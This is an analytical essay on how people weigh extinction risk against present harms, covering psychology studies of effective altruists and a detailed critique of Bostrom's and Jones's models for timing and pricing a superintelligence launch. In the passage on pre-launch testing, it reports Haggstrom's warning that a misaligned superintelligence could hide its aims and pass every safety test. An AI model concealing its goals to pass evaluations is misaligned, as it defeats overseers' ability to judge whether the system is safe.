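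A strict utilitarian has to accept both sets of statements, but most people aren't strict utilitarians. Among the general public, the two attitudes are only weakly related. In a further sample of 282 people, 43 per cent of those who scored above the midpoint on impartial beneficence also scored above it on instrumental harm, compared with 28 per cent of those who scored low on impartial beneficence. Kahane and colleagues found a much stronger link in a sample of moral philosophers, perhaps because philosophers who adopt a theory feel bound to accept its implications.

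They also found that people who cared more about future generations tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. That counts against the idea that caring about future people makes someone ruthless, at least among people who haven't adopted a theory about it.

A high score on impartial beneficence can reflect different moral views. One of its five statements is that failing to help someone is just as wrong as harming them. A person might agree because she thinks neglect is terrible, or because she thinks killing is no worse than neglect. Mihailov (2021), in *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, argues from the standpoint of Kantian ethics that this half of the scale isn't specific to utilitarian judgement. Kantians believe that we may never use people merely as a means, so if he is right, even someone with a very high score need not be willing to harm anyone.

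### Effective altruists and kidney donors

Effective altruists are a natural group to study because many longtermists belong to their movement. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. Both groups of altruists scored higher than the public on impartial beneficence, and the effective altruists scored highest.

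On instrumental harm, the effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above the donors. If the public's scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist was more accepting of instrumental harm than about 83 per cent of the public. This large difference poses a problem for Balwit's defence of longtermists as people who write at length about why nobody should cause harm for a good end. The movement's founding texts also reject instrumental harm.

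Law and colleagues had not predicted this result and describe the analysis as exploratory. They suggest that some effective altruists may have agreed with the more alarming statements to signal that they judge acts by their consequences, without intending to act on those statements. The researchers did not observe anyone causing harm. Most of the effective altruists were men and most of the donors were women, so gender may explain some of the gap between the two groups.

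The donors had undergone surgery for a stranger, yet they scored no higher than the public on instrumental harm, so impartial concern doesn't have to come with acceptance of such harm. The effective altruists may therefore differ in their philosophy rather than in how much they care about strangers. Someone who joins the movement after reading utilitarian books may well have formed her view of the trolley problem before she gave to charity. The study can't show whether the movement makes people more accepting of instrumental harm or attracts people who already accept it.

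The comparison also provides little evidence about existential risk, because it groups effective altruists who buy malaria nets with those who work on preventing an AI takeover. Those who worry most about extinction might be more or less willing to cause harm than the rest. To find out, researchers would need separate scores for longtermists and for members who give to global health, ideally from before and after they took up their causes.

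### What people think is bad about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States how bad extinction would be. They used the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes, which are no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everybody. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction. But most saw a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, so they did not find the loss of all later generations uniquely bad.

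More of them did so when the researchers told them to think about the long-term consequences, or when extinction would mean missing out on a utopia. Most people who fear extinction are apparently thinking of those who would die in it. If so, they aren't multiplying by 10¹⁶ future lives, and have no reason to accept unlimited harm for the sake of those lives. A campaign that emphasizes a utopian future might change how they think. Even then, people who judge an outcome to be worse won't necessarily accept harm to prevent it, and participants did not have to say how much harm they would accept.

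### Civil liberties after September 2001

When the American government sought wider powers after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, people had to consider whether to give up some liberties for security. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, analysed a national survey from the months after the attacks. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. People who distrusted the federal government were less willing to give up liberties for security, however threatened they felt.

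Fear did not always make people favour drastic measures. *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) distinguished between believing another attack was likely and feeling anxious about it. Americans who thought the threat was high tended to support the government's domestic and foreign policies. The minority who felt very anxious were less supportive of military action, perhaps because war also seemed dangerous. A frightened public might likewise split over whether to speed up AI development or stop it.

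This evidence bears more directly on accepting harm than the headline experiments do, but it concerns a different kind of danger. Terrorists had just killed nearly 3,000 people, and people had seen the pictures, whereas human extinction has never happened and many people doubt that AI could cause it. The burden would also fall on different people, since an AI pause would at first restrict a few large companies, while antiterrorism laws let the state watch ordinary citizens. The finding about trust probably applies best to AI, because someone who distrusts the government is unlikely to want it inspecting every computer, even if she thinks AI could kill her.

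The surveys also can't show that feeling threatened caused people to give up liberties. Some may have favoured a stronger state all along and seen threats more readily because of it.

### Who wants to slow AI down

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. How seriously they took the risks correlated strongly with when they wanted AGI. For example, experts who answered "soon" rated their agreement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly at 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who answered "never" averaged 1.8.

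Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, so his sample may contain too many experts with strong views. The correlation also doesn't show which belief came first. An expert who is excited about AGI might talk himself out of worrying about it. Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, two of which warned about advanced AI. Participants' views barely changed. But only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 for each passage, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

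Wanting to slow AI down is also a poor measure of how much harm someone accepts. An expert who wants to wait even though she thinks AGI would cure cancer is accepting a great deal of harm. Another expert may also want to wait but expect AGI to do little good, so she believes she is giving up little.

Public polls are similarly hard to interpret. People worry more about AI's immediate harms than about extinction, so a majority in favour of slowing AI down could be mainly concerned about jobs or misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI development and about policies for governing AI. But in their article they analyse only what people believed about the risks, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction made anyone more likely to support restrictions.

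People who reach opposite conclusions about AI may not differ much in their values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the conclusions and premises in what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of 9,182 pairings of an optimist with a pessimist. The disagreements arose mainly from forecasts and from beliefs about cause and effect.

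The AI scientist Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

This fits the earlier point that people with the same fear can make opposite choices, but podcast guests are an unusual group. Koçak and colleagues estimate that 42.5 per cent of the value judgements in these arguments were implicit, so the language models had to infer them. Two guests could also agree that extinction is unacceptable but disagree completely about what they would sacrifice to prevent it.

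### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody has directly tested whether focusing on extinction causes people to accept more present harm. The headline experiments changed what people read but did not measure how much harm they would accept. The studies of effective altruists and of Americans after 2001 measured acceptance of harm or of lost liberties without varying how much people thought about extinction. The April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, does not settle the question either, because a single crime does not show how common such attitudes are among people who share the fear.

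Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read about extinction, a disaster that kills a million people, or something harmless. They would then ask participants how long they would delay a cure to make AI safer, whether they would let the state read private messages to enforce a ban, and whether they would excuse violence against a developer. Comparing the first two groups would show whether extinction has an effect that a smaller disaster lacks. Researchers should also ask participants how large a risk of catastrophe they would run to get the cure sooner or to build the system before a rival does, because asking only about the harm they would accept for the sake of caution would miss people whose fear of extinction makes them want to hurry.

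## If only people alive today count, how long should advanced AI be delayed?

How large a risk someone should run to get a cure sooner depends on what she loses by waiting. Bostrom compares people alive today to a heart patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that opponents of superintelligence sometimes make. A roulette player who puts down the gun stays healthy, but everyone alive today is going to die, most of them within decades, unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might bring that improvement, but people who die before it arrives won't benefit.

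*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long people alive today should wait for advanced AI to be made safer. It takes a person-affecting view, so it gives no weight to later generations, unlike older models of the same choice that count everyone who might ever live. A second analysis, from the impersonal view, was planned but set aside, and it may never be completed.

### Launching now or never

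Bostrom's simplest model has only two choices: launch superintelligence today or never. He estimates that without it people would live another 40 years on average, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that with it medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that risk forever would live about 1,400 years on average.

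If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, the expected lifespan after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years people can expect without the launch as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. The break-even risk rises to 98.6 per cent if life after the launch is also twice as good. It falls to 33 per cent if life is no better and medicine adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 years instead of 40.

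He has since explained that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent, and that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. He doesn't claim that a risk that high is acceptable. Life expectancy is also an average. At a risk of 96 per cent it is 56 years, compared with 40 without launching, but in 24 cases out of 25 everybody dies at once.

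The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment immediately, that nothing else could extend life much, and that a person values her thousandth year as much as her next one. It assumes that death is the worst outcome, but some critics point out that a launch could go wrong in other ways, such as by leaving most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the system. Anyone who would rather die than live like that should accept less risk than the model implies.

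### When waiting pays

If people can choose when to launch advanced AI, they have to compare how fast safety research improves their odds with how fast they die while they wait. Let *P* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces *P* at a rate *r* per year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before a launch and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful one. Someone with a constant risk *m*₁ lives 1/*m*₁ years on average, so launching today gives them (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ expected years.

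Suppose she waits another year. Safety research lowers *P* by about *rP*, which is worth *rP*/*m*₁ years to her, and she also gets the year itself. Against that, she has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years she could have expected. Waiting therefore pays while *rP*/*m*₁ + 1 is greater than *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁. Multiplying by *m*₁ gives

*rP* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*).

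Take a starting risk of 50 per cent, with *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The right-hand side is 0.0125. If *r* is 1 per cent a year, the left-hand side is only 0.0057, so she should want to launch now. If *r* is 10 per cent, the left-hand side is 0.0507 and she should wait. As *P* falls, safety research has less risk left to remove and she has more to lose by dying first, so the two sides eventually meet. They meet at

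*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

which is 19.4 per cent in this case. A risk that starts at 50 per cent and shrinks continuously at 10 per cent a year takes about 9.5 years to get there. If *r* is 100 per cent, the sides meet at 2.4 per cent, after about 3 years.

Bostrom derives the same condition in an appendix. His table gives 9.4 years instead of 9.5 because it lists how much the risk falls over a whole year, and a yearly fall of 10 per cent corresponds to an *r* of 10.5 per cent. An *r* of 100 per cent corresponds to a yearly fall of 63 per cent, which he doesn't list, but 3 years fits between his 3.9 years for a fall of 50 per cent and 1.7 years for one of 90 per cent. His entry for a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year looks like a slip. He gives 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80 per cent, but his formula gives 31.4.

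The longest waits are justified when research lowers the risk fairly slowly, but enough to be worth waiting for. If research barely helps, waiting gains too little, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. The best wait also depends on the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best choice in Bostrom's table is to launch immediately at a starting risk of 5 per cent, wait eight months at 20 per cent and wait almost 14 years at 80 per cent.

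If launching now has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. This raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, though the launch would still have a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. If people could expect a million years of life instead of 1,400, the best wait would be only slightly shorter, at 9.1 years. But if they could expect only 60, it would be about 19.5 years. So the case for hurrying depends on medicine making lives radically rather than moderately longer.

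### How fast people are dying

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 0.78 per cent of the world's population a year. But in his formula he sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, because people have 40 years left on average. At that rate, 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die towards the end of those 40 years, whereas a constant rate makes many of their deaths come earlier.

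This difference changes the answers. With a 50 per cent risk and an *r* of 1 per cent, the right-hand side of the condition falls from 0.0125 to 0.0039. The left-hand side is still 0.0057, so waiting is now the better choice. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the death rate stays at 0.78 per cent, the best wait is about 20 years instead of 9.4. The death rate would actually rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhere between these two figures. Bostrom's advice not to fixate on the specific numbers is fair for a simple model, but his model's simplification always favours an earlier launch.

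Better medicine would also reduce the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years at a smaller risk of death than they now face in ten. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the likely course of safety research in detail. He has replied that progress on ageing has been slow, but that advancing it would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He also thinks AI short of superintelligence might help, in which case some of the hoped-for cures wouldn't have to wait for the dangerous launch of superintelligence.

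### Impatience, better lives and caution

People may not value all years equally, so Bostrom adds other considerations one at a time. The table shows how many years to wait when the starting risk is 50 per cent. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch now | 9.4 | 3.9 |
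| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Moderate risk aversion | 4.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At 3 per cent a year, a year counts for half as much if it lies about 23 years ahead. Centuries of extra life then lose most of their value, while the risk of dying at the launch keeps nearly all of its weight. This affects even the choice between launching now and never launching. If quality of life doesn't improve, a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the break-even risk from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is 50 per cent, and that research can't reduce it, should then never want a launch.

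If life would be much better afterwards, discounting can instead shorten the best delay, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. For example, if life would be twice as good, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

The prospect of a better life justifies launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, a person in the same position with a 3 per cent discount rate should still wait about three and a half years. The better that life would be, the more she wants to be sure of getting it, and during those years safety research improves her chances faster than the risk of dying first and the discount rate reduce its value to her.

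Bostrom accounts for risk aversion with a standard formula, and takes the degree of caution from health economists' studies of how people value extra years of life. With his middle figure, doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Including risk aversion lengthens most of the waits, but he concludes that it doesn't radically change the results.

The caution he assumes is quite mild. Without discounting, someone with 40 years left would accept a 50% chance of immediate death if surviving gave her more than 102 years from now. With the most cautious of his three figures, she would need about 116. Many people would refuse both offers. The studies also dealt with lifespans of ordinary length, so they provide little evidence about how people would value living from age 1,300 to 1,400.

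### A pause once the system exists

In the models so far, safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study the system itself under controlled conditions and use it in their work. Before that, they have to study weaker predecessors. He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for another five years, and only 2 per cent a year after that.

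On these figures, a pause of 1.3 years would cut a risk of 50 per cent to 26 per cent. Another five years at the lower rate would cut it only to 20 per cent, which helps explain why 1.3 years is the best pause in many of Bostrom's examples. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years across his eight scenarios.

Bostrom also asks what developers should do if they can speed up the work that comes before the pause. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away, and the risk is 50 per cent now and would fall by 5 per cent a year until then. In his model, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready.

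That plan launches at a risk of 26 per cent. Taking the full ten years and then pausing for 1.3 would reduce the risk to about 16 per cent. Hurrying is still better in the model because waiting would lose more through deaths, discounted years and postponed improvements, and the inflated death rate adds to that loss. The plan also assumes that rushing doesn't make the system more dangerous. The burst of progress in safety research once superintelligence exists is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it. Bostrom stresses that real pauses can also backfire in many ways.

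Developers can use tests to time a launch better than they could by fixing a date. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5 per cent or an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that its chance of failing a test equals its chance of killing everyone. If it passes, the chance that it is the safer kind rises to 83 per cent, and the overall risk drops from 42.5 to 18 per cent. If it fails, the overall risk rises to 76 per cent. Bostrom's model works the same way but with seven possible levels of danger and repeated tests, so developers launch early when a system keeps passing and hold back when it keeps failing.

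Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk. But the model assumes that a dangerous system will usually fail the tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well know enough about its situation to hide its aims. Such a system could pass every test, and each pass would make its developers more confident that it was safe.

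### Who would want it sooner

The best launch date depends on a person's age. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the simple formula implies that someone with a life expectancy of five years should want an immediate launch, while someone with eighty should want to wait about 15 years. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

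Prioritarianism, a view many people hold, gives extra weight to the interests of those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this view favours a shorter delay, because many of the worst off have less time to wait for advanced AI to become safer. People in poor countries are younger but still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and the sick and the elderly also have little time left.

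One could also argue that the young are worse off because they haven't yet had the seventy or so years that make a full life. An early launch could take those years from them, but not from a 90-year-old who has already had them. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify a significantly longer wait, but he rejects it because extra years would be worth far more if old people were healthy. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that they value the time they have, but people who won't give up more than a month for good health may also be unwilling to risk the whole year on a launch.

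The poor gain only if the treatment reaches them, and Bostrom sets aside most questions about how the benefits would be shared. The averages in his model can hide extreme inequality. Suppose only 1 per cent of people got 1,400 years and the rest lived out their usual 40. The average would be 53.6 years, so launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk of death below 25 per cent, even though 99 per cent of people would face that risk and gain nothing.

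Under the simple formula, the launch date wouldn't keep receding, though some critics worry that each year's population could repeat the calculation and decide to wait again. The risk at which people should launch stays the same from year to year, while the actual risk keeps falling towards it. In practice, however, Bostrom sees a danger of procrastination if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since they may always have decades to spare.

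### What life expectancy leaves out

Bostrom notes that *P* in his formulas can stand for the expected share of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. Critics infer from this that if a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone is worth taking for 1,400 years of life, it should be just as good to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live that long. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet if later generations matter even slightly, the gamble is worse than the certain killing, because it will probably leave no one alive to have descendants.

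He has replied that killing people at random may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He adds that the massacre leaves people with very unequal lives, which some find objectionable even if everyone had the same chance. These replies explain why someone could accept the gamble and reject the massacre. The first is less convincing when applied to developers, because a company that launches superintelligence is doing more than allowing technology to progress. Both replies also rely on considerations outside the life-expectancy formula, so a favourable result from the formula isn't enough to show that a launch would be right.

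People also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They may want their children to grow up, humanity to continue after them, or the world to remain one they understand. Bostrom thinks concern for family and friends roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. That argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to survive, which he has said belongs in a separate analysis. The person-affecting view can still include this wish, because living people have it.

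Even a modest wish of this kind makes a large difference. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who cares only about her own lifespan should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19 per cent. If she would give up a tenth of her expected years for the sake of those who come later, she could wait about 19.6 years, by which time the risk would be 6 per cent. She would still expect more than 800 years of life, and the launch would be about a third as likely to destroy humanity.

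Haggstrom thinks most people would dismiss as absurd an offer of a thousand years of life in return for even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse. He gives no survey evidence for this, but if he is right, anyone who launched advanced AI for these people's benefit would have to assume that those people don't know what is good for them.

Critics also say that no government should decide by a theory that is indifferent to extinction. They point out that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and store nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on people alive now and often leave their successors large debts. He thinks that helping existing citizens describes what governments do better than caring equally about everyone who might ever live. Others add that birth rates are falling and that most political arguments are about people alive now.

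This supports giving future people less weight, but not zero weight. Few politicians would consider it a minor problem if everyone became infertile tomorrow, even if they all lived out happy lives. Falling birth rates don't prove that people care nothing about future generations, since a couple who want one child instead of three may still care whether humanity survives.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He has also said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but regards it as one of several views that might deserve consideration. Haggstrom finds this evasive. He complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as the mere result of a calculation, and says Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the other. Working out what one moral view implies is legitimate,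 but Bostrom says that surgery is the appropriate comparison without limiting the claim to the person-affecting view, and a hurried reader could easily take that as his advice.

### Whether delay harms people

Some advocates of faster AI development go further than Bostrom. They argue that a pause would gravely harm billions of people, including the friends and parents of those who call for it. If a man dies of cancer because someone delayed the cure, they consider his death a harm rather than just a lost benefit. They also reject the argument that appeals to the astronomical number of people who could live in the future, because it gives almost no weight to everyone alive today.

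Their opponents reply that failing to help isn't the same as harming. A factory that gave patients cancer has harmed them, but a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure hasn't harmed the patients who die without it. But a state that enforces a pause is not much like the retired scientist. The advocates compare it to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating, which harms the patient rather than merely failing to help.

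The surgeon example supports the advocates' case only if the operation endangers nobody else. If the operation had a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone in the city, a police officer who stopped it would be protecting people, even though the patient might die as a result. At least one of these advocates concedes that his case depends largely on the risk from AI being low. So if delay is a harm, its supporters have to justify it, but they may be able to. On Bostrom's own formula, a 9.4-year wait can add about 210 years to the life expectancy of people alive now.

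### Gambling with other people's lives

The comparison with a heart patient fails on the question of consent, which Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for never discussing. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He doesn't insist on unanimity, because one person's refusal could then ban it forever.

Consent is a separate matter from the harms and benefits weighed in the formula. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the operation was her best chance, and a company that launched advanced AI without asking people would wrong them in a similar way, even if their life expectancy rose. By the same reasoning, people who understood a 19 per cent risk and freely accepted it would have much less to complain about, though the risk would be no smaller.

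A majority vote can't give a developer the kind of consent that a patient gives a surgeon. If 60 per cent of the world voted for a launch, more than 3 billion people would face a danger they had not accepted, and young children couldn't meaningfully agree. Voters would also need to know the size of the risk, which experts dispute. Haggstrom's proposal would therefore leave some people with a valid complaint, but it would make the decision more legitimate and be a great improvement on letting a few executives decide.

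Someone dying of cancer never consented to a delay either, and if every policy needed the consent of everyone it affected, nobody could launch advanced AI or pause it. A launch still needs more agreement than a pause, because a pause doesn't cause the illnesses that people continue to suffer from, and because people can reconsider a pause but can't reverse the extinction that a launch might cause.

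The delay is just as irreversible for patients who die during it. Haggstrom's majority could make them wait longer than a fair weighing of their interests would allow, especially if most voters were young and healthy. A vote to delay would be easier to justify to those patients if researchers used the time to make the launch safer.

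## How much existential risk should a society accept for growth, or pay to avoid?

People voting on a launch would think about money as well as medicine. AI that could do research by itself might speed up invention and make everyone many times richer. Economists have a way to weigh income against the risk of death, because workers make this trade-off when they take dangerous jobs for higher pay. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which an economics journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

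### What a planner would risk for growth

Jones imagines a planner who makes decisions for all of society to maximize its expected welfare. The planner needs to know what a year of life is worth. In the United States, preventing the death of a 40-year-old is typically valued at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years the person would lose. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

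Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year the planner lets it run, and each of those years carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Since life is worth six times consumption, that risk is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. The 10 per cent gain is larger, so she lets the AI run. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the loss is equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption, and she shuts the AI down at once. Jones made up both risk figures, but he thinks either could be right.

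The same arithmetic applies to a pause. If pausing for a year means growth of 2 per cent instead of 10, people will be about 8 per cent poorer from then on than without the pause. That loss is as bad as an extinction risk of 8 ÷ 6, or 1.3 per cent, so looking only at income, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 1.3 percentage points.

Rich people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another pay rise, so the planner becomes more cautious as AI makes people richer. How quickly this happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3 it adds a quarter as much.

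A simplified example, which isn't Jones's own, shows how much this number matters. In it, death has a value of 0, a year at today's consumption has a value of 6, and AI either kills everyone or raises consumption tenfold. With logarithmic utility, the increase adds 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so a year is then worth 8.3. The gamble breaks even when the chance of surviving, multiplied by 8.3, equals 6, which happens at a risk of about 28 per cent.

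| Risk aversion | Value of a year at ten times the consumption | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if consumption became unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.30 | 28% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.50 | 8% | 8% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. At 2, the value of a year of life can't exceed 7, and most of the possible improvement comes from the first tenfold increase in consumption. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any gamble. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who work on the subject assume risk aversion above 1.

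In his own model, the planner can stop the AI at any time. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, a planner with logarithmic utility runs it for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold in that time, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With risk aversion of 2, she stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. With risk aversion of 3, she stops after less than two and a half years.

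### Longer lives and ordinary growth

In a second version of Jones's model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, which could kill everyone at that point. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. The table gives the largest risk the planner should accept. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

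| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Some of these risks are lower than in the tenfold example, even when consumption becomes infinite, because a society that expects to get richer without AI has less reason to gamble on it. At 2 per cent a year, consumption rises tenfold in about 115 years anyway, so AI mostly makes people rich sooner. With risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of 14.3 per cent for a singularity if consumption would otherwise stand still, and half that if it would grow by 2 per cent a year.

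Longer lives make a much bigger difference than extra consumption. Extra consumption is worth less and less to someone who already has plenty, but an extra year of life is worth as much as the year that extinction would take away. In Jones's baseline, the planner gives each year's welfare 2 per cent less weight than the year before, 1 per cent because people die and 1 per cent because she discounts later welfare (after allowing for births). The future is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, years of welfare at full weight. Halving the death rate cuts the yearly decline to 1.5 per cent and raises the total to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. Leaving aside any gain in consumption, she should then accept an extinction risk of up to 25 per cent.

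A planner who cares more about later generations accepts less existential risk if AI only makes people richer, but more if AI also halves the death rate. In the first case, when Jones lowers the discount rate, the existential risk she accepts for a singularity falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with risk aversion of 2, and it approaches zero as she comes to value all future years equally. In the second case, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. At the lower discount rate, the value she places on future years falls by only 0.05 per cent a year with AI, compared with 0.55 per cent without it, so the future is worth eleven times as much to her with AI.

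This result depends less on longer lives than it appears to, because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later century. Births and deaths affect his total only through the difference between them. The same planner would therefore accept a 91 per cent risk of extinction, which few parents would agree to, for a policy that left life expectancy unchanged and raised the birth rate by half a percentage point. Jones also gives an example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. That is still a huge gamble, and justifying it still depends on counting a larger population as better.

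The planner also has to choose now or never. If she could wait for a safer system, Bostrom's argument that utilitarians should accept long delays would apply to her too. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk, and that his calculation applies once it can't. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post extending *The A.I. Dilemma*, tried to calculate how long the planner should pause. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made it settle on answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected results show that some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original results showed none.

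### Whose consumption, and whose risk

Jones points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to accept existential risk for growth. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of her life at only 2.5 years' consumption. She would let the AI run at a yearly risk of 2 per cent, whereas the average American would stop it immediately. A decision made in Washington or San Francisco could therefore be too cautious for most of the world, at least if the new wealth reached everyone.

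But the formula fails for very poor people. With risk aversion of 2, it gives a year of life a negative value for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and don't think they would be better off dead. Jones mentions an argument that a year of life must be worth at least a year's consumption, because people must be alive to consume anything. His numbers are a reasonable guide for an American planner, but we can't use them to decide what risk the world's poor should accept.

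His model, like Bostrom's life-expectancy formula, treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk than the limits in his tables.

### How much to pay for safety

A society can also accept AI and spend money on making it less dangerous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at the same $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output (GDP) per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that comes to $5,000 a year each, or more than 5 per cent of GDP. How much of this a government should spend depends on how much of the risk the money would remove, so a programme that would remove half the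 danger is worth half as much.

Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk from Covid-19 of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The comparison may understate the case for spending on AI safety, because Covid mostly killed old people, while extinction would also kill the young, who have many more years to lose. On the other hand, Americans could see people dying of Covid and had some idea how to avoid infection, whereas governments have less idea what spending would help prevent an AI takeover.

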